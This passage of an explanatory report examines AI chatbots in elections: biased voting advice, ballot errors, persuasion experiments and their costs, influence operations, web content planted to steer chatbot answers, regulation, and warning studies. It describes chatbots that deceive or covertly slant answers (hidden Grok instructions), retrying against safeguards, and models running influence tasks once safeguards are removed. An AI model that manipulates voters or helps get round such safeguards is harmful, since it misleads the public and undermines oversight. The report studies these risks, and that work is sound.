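The Dutch data protection authority had found a similar pattern a year earlier. Shortly before the general election of 29 October 2025, it asked four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat) to advise invented voters, and compared the results with StemWijzer and another voting tool, Kieskompas. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Four parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their positions.

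Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that 30% of the chatbots' voting advice favored the PVV and 25% favored GroenLinks-PvdA. The Star's *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) reports that polls at the time put the parties at 20% and 16%.

The polls are too generous a benchmark, because the invented voters did not mirror the electorate. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report that the authority used 200 profiles for each party in parliament. With 15 parties, a tool that matched every profile to its own party would have named those two only 2 times in 15, or about 13%. (Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500 profiles, which does not fit 200 per party, but the 13% holds for any number as long as each party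 had the same.)

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said that one party on each side "kind of sucked up all the votes in that corner". He suggested that a well-known party on the voter's side of the spectrum is a safe choice for a system that predicts likely words. His explanation fits the German results fairly well, and it means small parties have the most to lose from this kind of advice.

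Tools built specifically for voters can fail in the same way if they use a language model to match voters with parties. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, several websites offered AI-generated voting advice, and local media found that one recommended parties that weren't standing. The interior minister told parliament that such answers remain unreliable even when the model is given very strict instructions, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (2026). By then, one of the sites, which was built on Claude, had gone offline.

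### Getting the ballot wrong

Voters in the United States choose mostly between two parties, so it matters less if a chatbot confuses parties with similar positions. But the chatbot has to know who is on the ballot, which depends on the voter's address.

In October 2026, The Washington Post asked six popular chatbots to write voter guides for an address in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 of them in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. Every voter had a race for the House of Representatives, but 48% of the guides did not say which district the address was in, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one. About 41% of all the guides gave the right district.

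A chatbot could therefore look accurate by leaving the district out. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest errors mainly for this reason, while Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. ChatGPT still listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. For Wyoming, Claude presented the state treasurer and a candidate for superintendent of schools as rivals for the US Senate.

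Some of the mistakes came from other AI systems. ChatGPT put a county in Georgia in the wrong district because it relied on a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected the error. Most guides included a warning that they might contain errors, often below hundreds of words of confident detail. After the Post contacted the companies, Amazon paused Alexa's voter guides.

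Other tests produced error rates from about 5% to 36%:

| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner, October 2026 | Answers to all election questions with a clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Answers about how to vote that were wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Election answers with at least one factual error | nearly 36% |

The Forum AI figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The tests' results probably differ partly because Gardner counted only clear errors and partly because Gardner's questions came from popular Google searches. Errors that could make someone miss a deadline, vote on the wrong day or skip a required step are more worrying than the totals, and Gardner found them in 5.9% of answers about how to vote.

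Gardner found errors or outdated facts in about a third of Claude's answers about how to vote, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In three states, chatbots also gave a refusal, an error message or no response to 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### Should chatbots refuse?

The Dutch authority wants companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Van der Burgt compares requests for such advice to requests for help with improvised weapons, which chatbots already decline.

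The number of voters one chatbot can influence is a better argument for refusal than the danger of its advice. A friend's bad advice affects one vote, and other people's friends will err in other directions, but a chatbot repeats the same bias to everyone who asks. If 3% of German voters had followed Gemini's advice instead of the expert model's, the AfD's share would have been about 0.3 percentage points higher (3% of the ten-point difference between the two). A shift of that size would rarely decide who governs, but the BSW missed the 5% it needed for seats in 2025 by less. Such a shift could happen without anyone intending it, and a company that did intend it could easily hide it, because outsiders cannot inspect how the chatbot arrives at its advice.

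The argument against refusal is that people who know least about politics have the most to gain. In the German study, the predicted improvement in agreement was 43% larger for voters with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. Many of these people will never use the Wahl-O-Mat, so a refusal may leave them to choose by habit or from an advertisement.

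This argument has a gap, because nobody in the study asked for advice or followed it. The survey had already asked each person for their position on every issue and how much it mattered to them, which may be the hardest part for someone with little interest in politics. People who know little about politics are also the least likely to notice when a chatbot confuses the parties.

Refusal is also hard to enforce. OpenAI announced before the 2024 US election that ChatGPT would not recommend candidates even when asked explicitly, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually named a party when pressed. Few Claude users ask for a recommendation.

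A chatbot's refusal to recommend a candidate or party matters more when the voter has little other help. A German can use the Wahl-O-Mat, which openly matches voters with parties and covers nearly every party. An American trying to choose a county judge may have no such tool and very little news coverage. But a chatbot also has the least reliable information to draw on in such races, so a confident recommendation would be hardest to justify there.

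### Comparing without recommending

A chatbot can set out where the candidates stand and leave the choice to the voter, rather than refuse to answer or recommend someone. ChatGPT did this for Adam Johnson in West Virginia and told him that it shouldn't say how to vote, according to NPR. It also almost never endorsed anyone in the Princeton audit.

NPR interviewed voters but did not test the chatbots' answers, so its report gives no error rates. Several people used chatbots for local races with little news coverage, or to make tables comparing candidates for governor. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser", and the researcher Rafael Batista warned that a chatbot may select points that reinforce a voter's existing leanings, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

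A comparison of candidates can also steer voters. If someone names three priorities and gets a table in which one candidate matches all three, the table effectively recommends that candidate. The choice of issues in the table matters as much as the information listed for each. Still, a voter can more easily check a claim that a candidate opposes a tax than a claim that the candidate is the best match.

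Restricting a chatbot's sources makes its answers even easier to check. Before Germany's election in February 2025, Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about the parties from their manifestos. If a manifesto doesn't cover the question, the chatbot is meant to report that instead of guessing. It attributes each position to the party rather than presenting it as fact, and users can run a separate web search to check a manifesto's claims. Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a determined user could still push it toward a biased answer.

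Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped build a more limited chatbot for Dutch voters. It explains the statements and difficult terms in a voting advice application, using answers that researchers wrote in advance. This addresses the problem that IO+ ran into with StemWijzer, while the matching still follows a published formula. But the chatbot can answer only the questions the researchers expected.

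## What would persuasion at scale take?

A voter who asks a chatbot for advice has already given it their attention. Anyone who wants to change an election result must get the attention of many people who did not ask for advice, and then change their minds. Campaigns, foreign governments, AI companies and people who write material for chatbots to find go about this in different ways.

### Persuasion and manipulation

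In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them. The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the influencer's aim, which is to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the influencer considers faulty. On his account, a campaigner who stirs up more fear of crime than she thinks the facts justify is manipulating voters, even if every figure she quotes is correct.

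An openly partisan chatbot that argues for tax cuts passes both tests, provided its operator believes the argument. Users know which side it is on and can look for flaws in its argument.

A selective but true explanation is harder to classify. The chatbot in the earlier example reports accurate figures on a city's bus subsidy but leaves out that passenger numbers were already falling. Users can inspect the figures but can't weigh the decline if they don't know about it. On Noggle's account, this is manipulation if the operator left the decline out because it undermines the argument. But lawyers also argue selectively, and jurors expect it because the other side speaks next. The same explanation could therefore be fair from a chatbot with a party label and manipulative from one that presents itself as neutral. A general assistant might also omit the decline without anyone intending it, which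 would mislead users but not manipulate them.

A hidden agenda is manipulative even when the arguments are good. If a company secretly instructs its assistant to promote a universal basic income, users can inspect each argument but don't know why they are hearing it. Knowing the reason would affect how much they believed, since warnings about ChatGPT's bias made it less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

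Researchers rarely measure persuasion and manipulation separately. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) explicitly counts deception as a form of persuasion, and the chatbots in the largest experiments made many false claims. Figures for how persuasive AI is therefore usually include some manipulation.

### Reach multiplied by effect

As Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out, voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, but the effect on an election depends on both:

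change in vote share = share of voters who have the conversation × effect on those who do

Suppose a state has one million voters, and campaign A sends all of them a text message from a chatbot. Tadepalli cites a 2026 campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. At that rate, 17,000 people would reply. Suppose talking to the chatbot raises the share of them who vote for A by two percentage points, roughly what Lin and colleagues found for voting intentions in the US presidential race. Campaign A then gains 17,000 × 0.02 = 340 votes, or 0.034 percentage points statewide.

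| Hypothetical case | Votes A gains | Votes B gains | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A uses the chatbot | 340 | 0 | A +340 |
| Only A uses it, and a third of the effect lasts until the election | 113 | 0 | A +113 |
| Both use it equally well | 340 | 340 | 0 |
| Both use it, but B gets half as many replies | 340 | 170 | A +170 |
| Only A uses it, and 40% of voters have the conversation | 8,000 | 0 | A +8,000 |

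The effects cancel out only if both campaigns reach the same number of people and those people are equally easy to persuade. A campaign that starts earlier or has a better list of phone numbers keeps an advantage. Reach also matters a lot. In the example, making the chatbot twice as persuasive would gain A another 340 votes, while getting 40% of voters to talk to it would gain thousands.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

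Chatbots seemed more persuasive than advertising in earlier comparisons, but those comparisons took their results for each from separate studies. Chen and colleagues tested both in the same experiments. In the first, about 5,200 Americans watched a three-minute video of a teacher, talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or watched an unrelated video. The teacher and the chatbot both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, but the effect shrank to about five points after five weeks. Telling people that the chatbot was a human made no difference.

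The second experiment compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms, and the minimum wage. Again the chatbot did no better than the advertisements, and by one measure it did slightly worse.

These experiments probably understate how persuasive a current chatbot can be. The researchers modelled their prompts on door-to-door canvassing, telling the chatbot to listen, show compassion and build rapport. It typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, replies full of facts persuaded people more than this approach did.

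To turn the effects into costs, Chen and colleagues started from the five-point effect that remained after five weeks. For advertisements, they assumed that people who see one on YouTube would move only 1% as far as people in a survey who have to pay attention, which leaves 0.05 percentage points. Campaign professionals put the price at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each:

$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

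For chatbots, they paid to recruit real users and assumed that the full five points would carry over:

| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost ÷ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms, no reward | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta's platforms, $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all the rest of the money was spent on getting people to talk to it. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives a range of $48 to $75.

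The chatbots' apparent advantage depends on the two assumptions about real-world effects. The 1% assumed for advertisements was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the researchers consulted. The median expert expected advertisements to keep 14% of their effect, which would cut their cost from $100 to about $7 per voter. If chatbots also kept only 14%, their cost would rise to between about $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues chose the low figure because field experiments on campaigning often find minimal effects, and they acknowledge they may be overstating the chatbots' effect. A "persuaded voter" here is also someone who changed their mind about tuition fees, which is easier to achieve than changing a vote for president.

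The researchers conclude that advertising is currently easier to scale than the chatbot. A month of advertising on YouTube could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000 of them, whereas the chatbot could persuade 5,500 of the roughly 110,000 active users in the whole US survey panel. On Meta's platforms, 8,253 people saw the offer of a dollar, and 73 of them exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot. If that rate held for half of all American adults, the chatbot would persuade 57,000 people, more than the month on YouTube. But the researchers doubt it would hold, since people tend to respond better to a university than to other advertisers.

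### Campaigns

Campaigns have money, voter lists and a legal right to argue for their side. In the 2026 midterms they used AI mostly to make conventional ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 ads made with AI by early September. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) gives the October total as $137 million and adds that more than 70% of the videos did not disclose that they used AI. An AI-made ad may be cheaper to produce, but it still has to compete for viewers like any other ad.

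Texting bots are more like the chatbots in the experiments. A person usually writes the first message, and the bot takes over if the voter replies (Javaid 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). One company, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million messages by July and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. It said 5% to 10% of people reply, and a tenth to a fifth of those exchange ten or more texts. That reply rate is well above the 1.7% in Tadepalli's example, but the company was selling the service.

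Voters' patience is the main limit on persuasion at scale. A woman in Ohio told Javaid that she gets up to five political texts a day and cannot tell who sends them. Candidates also face a risk, because a bot that speaks in a candidate's voice can make false or offensive statements.

### Do tailored messages work better?

Worries about tailored political messages go back to Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used personal data in campaigns around 2016. Simon writes in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that later research has largely debunked claims about the power of such targeting.

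AI has revived the idea by making it cheap to write a different message for every voter, but the evidence that tailoring works is mixed. New Atlas covered early research in which GPT-4 was better at changing people's minds than the average person was, and its lead grew when it had more information about the people it was trying to persuade. But when Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for individual users in 2024, the tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Personalisation also added little in the much larger British experiments.

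Campaigns may gain more from using personal data to decide whom to contact. In the petition experiments, chatbots changed the opinions of opponents but got supporters to sign, so it would help to know which group a voter belongs to before the conversation starts. Texting bots collect that kind of information.

### Foreign and covert operators

A covert operator can invent people and organisations, and AI makes it quicker to write in their names in many languages. Small open models can be trained to persuade, so the operator doesn't need a commercial chatbot. If the operator uses one anyway, its safeguards will stop many requests but not all. Anthropic reports that in simulated conversations with people running influence operations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%.

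AI companies and governments have documented real attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This misuse included influence operations, and those responsible for the misuse included state propaganda institutions. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that extremist groups used AI to expand recruitment. The institute cautions that such examples do not show how effective the influence was.

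The little evidence available suggests that covert influence operations using ChatGPT were mostly ineffective. Tadepalli recounts that in OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, none of five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Covert operators can produce far more text than before, but strangers still have little reason to read it. But these reports cover only operations that somebody caught, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to find.

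### Companies that control chatbots

Companies that run popular assistants already have an audience, which everyone else has to pay to reach. About 8% of US adults used chatbots for information on the midterms. If one company served all of them and slanted its answers enough to move each person's chance of voting for a candidate by two percentage points, the total shift would be 0.16 points, nearly five times the effect of the hypothetical text campaign. An opponent could not easily offset this shift because they could not respond inside the same chatbot.

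However, a company's control over its chatbot is imperfect. Roose, in *The chat-bot culture wars are here*, notes that models do not always follow instructions, and xAI's models long leaned left despite Elon Musk's wishes. Outsiders can also test a popular chatbot, and customers can stop using it. In the eight-week field experiment, a secret instruction had very little effect, although that chatbot had to bring up the subject itself.

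The documented cases are xAI's changes to Grok, which users noticed within days or weeks. There is no comparable evidence that a company has secretly slanted its answers to help a candidate. Governments may also try to use companies' control over their chatbots for their own ends. In 2025, a state attorney general pressured AI companies over chatbots' unflattering answers about Donald Trump, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. Two free-speech experts told Platformer that the law favoured the companies, but none of the companies' leaders had publicly defended the right to give such answers.

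### Material planted for chatbots to find

Because chatbots search the web, a person can influence their answers without controlling the model or contacting voters. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (The Straits Times, 2026), republished from a July New York Times report, describes how Dustin Lloyd did this in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. A chatbot had recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses. Lloyd cared about small businesses too, but his website hardly showed it. After he added a page of questions and answers about himself, the chatbot favoured him.

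Chatbots' answers to the same question vary, so comparing one answer before with one after cannot prove that the website caused the change. But a new page should have the most effect in a local race with few other sources. Caucus AI, a company that tracks chatbots' political answers, found that new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes.

Lloyd used CampSight, the progressive group Run for Something's tool for assessing what chatbots can find about a candidate. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), the group's technology chief said that candidates have "an immense amount of control". By October, consultants were charging from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars a month, according to *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. One firm proposed that the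 Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts publish hundreds of policy pages and pay for placements on websites that chatbots already cite. The campaign did not respond to Reuters, and the report does not establish whether the campaign accepted the proposal.

Others are less sure how much anyone can control chatbots' answers. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told The New York Times that the models change too unpredictably for campaigns to control the process. Party strategists told NOTUS that answers are hard to shift because chatbots draw on so many sources, and that campaigns already find Wikipedia difficult to edit. These limits protect well-known politicians more than obscure ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that chatbots probably favour candidates who get more attention in the local press and on social media, so a candidate with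 little coverage has good reason to publish more.

A campaign can put accurate positions on its own website without manipulating anyone, and voters benefit if a chatbot can find them. Planting praise that looks as if it came from independent citizens is different, because the chatbot may pass it on as evidence and the voter will not know who wrote it. People with no interest in accuracy can use the same methods. Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm in Washington, found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards were easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual ones.

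Search companies can remove or demote sites that try to trick their AI. *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026) reports that Google clarified its spam rules to this effect. The following week, a specialist in search rankings still got Google's AI to describe him as good at building sandcastles.

### The alarmed case and the sceptical case

Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI is already within the human range at influencing people, can go well beyond the best humans, and may do so soon. An AI with that ability could help itself or its owners take power. Even without a takeover, it could spread false beliefs when societies face decisions about AI, or lock in people's preferences before they have thought them through. The victories over champion debaters support the claim that AI is already within the human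 range, and no experiment so far points to a limit on AI's persuasive ability.

Such an AI might not need exceptional arguments. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, expects political groups to shape opinion by producing large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, without any psychological profiling. *Risks from AI persuasion* observes that short contacts with strangers rarely change anyone much, while friends and partners probably influence people a great deal. Time spent in personal conversation is scarce, but AI can supply it without limit. If people come to talk with a chatbot every day as they would with a friend, even an ordinary persuader could have a large effect. This is the most convincing argument for alarm because it accepts the sceptics' point about strangers.

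Simon replies that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting an opinion they already hold is harder still. People also discount sources they distrust, and every campaign competes with everything else on a voter's phone. Simon and Altay (2025) find in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that traditional sources of influence mattered far more than AI in the 2024 elections, before which many people had predicted a wave of AI misinformation.

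Tadepalli makes the same argument about 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-made ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If AI had made those ads unusually persuasive, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But most of the money went to videos, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots.

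The two camps largely agree about the present. Linch's October article concludes that AI out-persuades professionals in experiments but probably not in the real world. The camps differ over whether attention will remain scarce. The sceptics' argument is much stronger for campaigns and foreign operators, which have to win attention from people who would rather be doing something else, than for a company with a popular assistant. The company already has its users' attention, and so does anyone whose material the assistant quotes.

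## Which rules and safeguards could protect voters?

A company can slant its own chatbot, a campaign can use bots to persuade voters, and a nonpartisan assistant can give the wrong registration deadline. These harms have different causes, so a rule that prevents one may not prevent the others.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, including about uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

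That exception means the order mainly targets concealment. A hidden instruction like the one that made Grok bring up South Africa would break the rule, but the same instruction in a published prompt might not. The rule also applies only to intentional slant, and much of the left lean that researchers measure may be unintentional.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must get a model's usage policy, a summary of its training or testing, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, results of bias tests that use paired political requests, and any changes the company made to comply with another country's laws. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance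 expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The contract language has become milder since then. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas" in its first draft. It removed that example in June 2026 but kept the neutrality principle, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause no longer bans partisan judgments and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to keep the model accurate and objective. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases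 bias.

These rules don't apply to the answers a voter gets from ChatGPT at home. The clause covers products the government buys that handle government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The executive order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace.

Critics fear that the order will affect private chatbots anyway. EFF, a digital rights organisation, calls it "heavy-handed censorship". The Democratic senator Ed Markey wrote to AI companies that their federal contracts, some worth billions of dollars, give them a reason to avoid answers that would upset the administration. Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech foundation, told the R Street Institute, a think tank, that things get "hairy" when government decides what such principles mean in practice.

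The political case for this objection is stronger than the legal one. Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* explains that the US government may choose its own message when it spends public money but may not coerce other people's speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to fund family planning services without funding abortion counselling. By that reasoning, an agency can choose which chatbot its staff use. The R Street Institute thinks a conflict with the First Amendment is unlikely.

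The harder case would be a company that trains one model for all its customers and changes everyone's answers to keep a federal contract. There is no documented example of this. In *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, Roytburg (2025) describes complaints about bias as a serious business risk for AI companies, but Anthropic began training for even-handedness more than a year before the order.

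### What European law covers

The European Union regulates private chatbots directly, mostly through its AI Act. Four sets of rules bear on political persuasion:

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from | Does it reach an ordinary chatbot answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | February 2025 | Only in extreme cases |
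| Political advertising rules | Messages from political actors, or paid messages designed to influence a vote | October 2025 | Not unless somebody sponsors the message |
| Duty to disclose AI | Systems that talk with people | August 2026 | Yes, but the provider only has to make clear that it is an AI |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Systems intended to influence elections or how people vote | December 2027 | Probably not |

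To apply the ban on manipulation to a secretly partisan assistant, a regulator would have to show that the technique seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a different decision, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. The Act doesn't settle whether a changed vote is such a harm. The eight-week experiment with hidden arguments for and against a universal basic income shows how difficult the proof could be, because it clearly deceived people but hardly changed their opinions.

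The advertising rules require a label that identifies the sponsor, and they limit the use of personal data to target voters. They would probably cover a party's own persuader bot and any chatbot answers in which a party paid to appear. An unpaid answer to a voter's question isn't an advertisement, even if it is slanted.

The EU's high-risk duties, which include risk assessment, record-keeping and human oversight, are the rules that best fit the persuader chatbots in the experiments. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027, so they will not be in force for France's presidential election in April 2027. They depend on what the provider intends the system to do, so they would cover a bot built to win votes for a candidate but probably not a general assistant that leans left. It is less clear whether they would cover a chatbot that recommends parties to voters. Its maker could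 argue that it only informs people, but a recommendation is hard to separate from an attempt to influence a vote.

The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to regulating general-purpose models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks that companies should assess. The assessment covers what a model could do across a large population, and doesn't require individual answers to be balanced.

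The United States has no federal law on the use of AI in elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the political scientist Lia Merivaki therefore advised state and local governments to write their own rules. California already prohibits using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about whether it is a bot.

### What the companies promise

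Company policies cover ordinary chatbots, but they mainly restrict what *users* do. Under its election policy, updated in October 2026, OpenAI prohibits political ads on its platform and the use of its products for mass campaign messages, even honest ones. Campaigns may use ChatGPT for work such as translation and internal briefings. Anthropic prohibits deceptive campaigns but considers writing campaign material a legitimate use. An honest, clearly labelled chatbot built to persuade voters would therefore break OpenAI's rules but apparently not Anthropic's.

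Other companies had published less by June, when *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared their plans. Google's election statement covered links to official sources and the labelling of AI-made media, but not political bias. Meta's covered advertising and interference but didn't mention safeguards for its own chatbot. Microsoft had apparently not updated the commitments it made before the 2024 elections, and xAI had no clear election policy.

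Official voting data addresses a different harm, such as missing a deadline because of a chatbot's mistake. OpenAI shows information from the nonprofit Democracy Works directly in ChatGPT. Anthropic first used a banner linking to the same organisation's voter site. In October it announced it would add the organisation's data and live results to Claude, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026).

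Official data would probably reduce errors, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton in which chatbots answered questions about eligibility and when, where and how to vote accurately about 92% to 95% of the time. The models were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Gardner found a higher error rate, but the two audits used different questions. A proper test would ask the same chatbot the same questions with and without the official data.

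Data on polling places also doesn't cover voters' other questions, such as those about a candidate's record on housing. To answer those, the chatbot has to search the web and choose its sources. In Anthropic's tests with questions about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 started a web search 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. Otherwise, they relied on training text that could be months out of date.

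### Can the models resist misuse?

Anthropic is unusual in publishing scores for its election safeguards. In April 2026 it reported results for 600 prompts. Half were harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and half were legitimate ones, such as for campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the prompts and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Including legitimate requests is sensible because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.

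The scores were lower, at 94% and 90%, in the simulated influence operations mentioned earlier. Such a score can overstate the protection, because an operator can try again and needs only one success to get a usable piece of propaganda. If each attempt had a 6% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. Real attempts are not independent, and the company may notice the pattern and close the account.

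Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were in place. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks without safeguards, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. Operators who run an open model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

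Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic released the dataset for its even-handedness test, but its April update gives only scores and a short description for the misuse tests. OpenAI's election policy gives no misuse scores. Anthropic estimated in October that about 0.002% of conversations broke its election rules, which would be about five in a sample of 250,000. After the midterms, it again described misuse as rare. Both statements cover only misuse Anthropic recognised, and a careful operator would try to look like an ordinary user.

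The larger gap is that a usage policy doesn't restrain the company that wrote it. If a company's leaders decided to favour a candidate, its misuse team couldn't stop them by banning users.

### Warning people about persuasion

Warnings change how people read what chatbots write, so they don't depend on detecting which chatbots are trying to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning in two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

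In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcomes measured were the average of four opinions and a decision about which of two housing organisations should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which side the chatbot was instructed to argue. In both experiments, the chatbot argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale.

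Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand found that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%), or about two points on the 100-point scale. That is a useful result for a single paragraph of text, but people read the warning immediately before the conversation. Users might soon ignore a notice they see every day, as they do with cookie banners.

As in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the percentage may understate the protection, because some people would have changed their answers without any persuasion. Suppose people moved eight points without a warning and four with one, but two points of each came from answering again. The warning would then have cut the chatbot's effect from six points to two, a reduction of two thirds instead of half.

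Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no significant effect beyond that of the general warning. They could probably tell from its first reply. The estimates in that experiment were imprecise, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Labelling the speaker as an AI seems to help much less. In the studies described earlier, labelling the source as human or AI made no significant difference. The EU's disclosure duty therefore protects people from being deceived about who is talking to them, but probably not from being persuaded. To reduce persuasion, a notice would have to tell people about the chatbot's purpose or possible bias.

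### Do warnings make people distrust good answers?

A warning that made people doubt everything would leave them worse informed. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in AI generally; they estimated a drop of 0.8 points out of 100, and their data rule out a drop much larger than two. But they did not test whether warned people also discounted a balanced or accurate explanation. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings about ChatGPT's bias kept people further from the consensus among economists.

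Warnings may weaken an AI's persuasive effect less when its evidence is strong. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told believers in a conspiracy theory that an AI would try to change their minds, its effect fell by only about a sixth. People may dismiss one-sided advocacy more readily than facts they can check. However, the studies used different wording and topics, and the drop in the conspiracy study could be due to chance.

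Longer training can also work. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model being trained. The exercise improved their knowledge of AI and made them less susceptible to persuasive AI in several realistic scenarios. But neither their self-reported knowledge nor their trust in AI explained the protection. A school could therefore raise students' scores on an AI literacy questionnaire without making them harder for AI to persuade.

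Warnings do little to help someone who gets a wrong polling date, because doubting the date doesn't tell them the right one. Warnings also seem to fail when the influence is hard to notice. In the autocomplete experiments, warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not change how much it shifted their attitudes.

### Testing the same questions again and again

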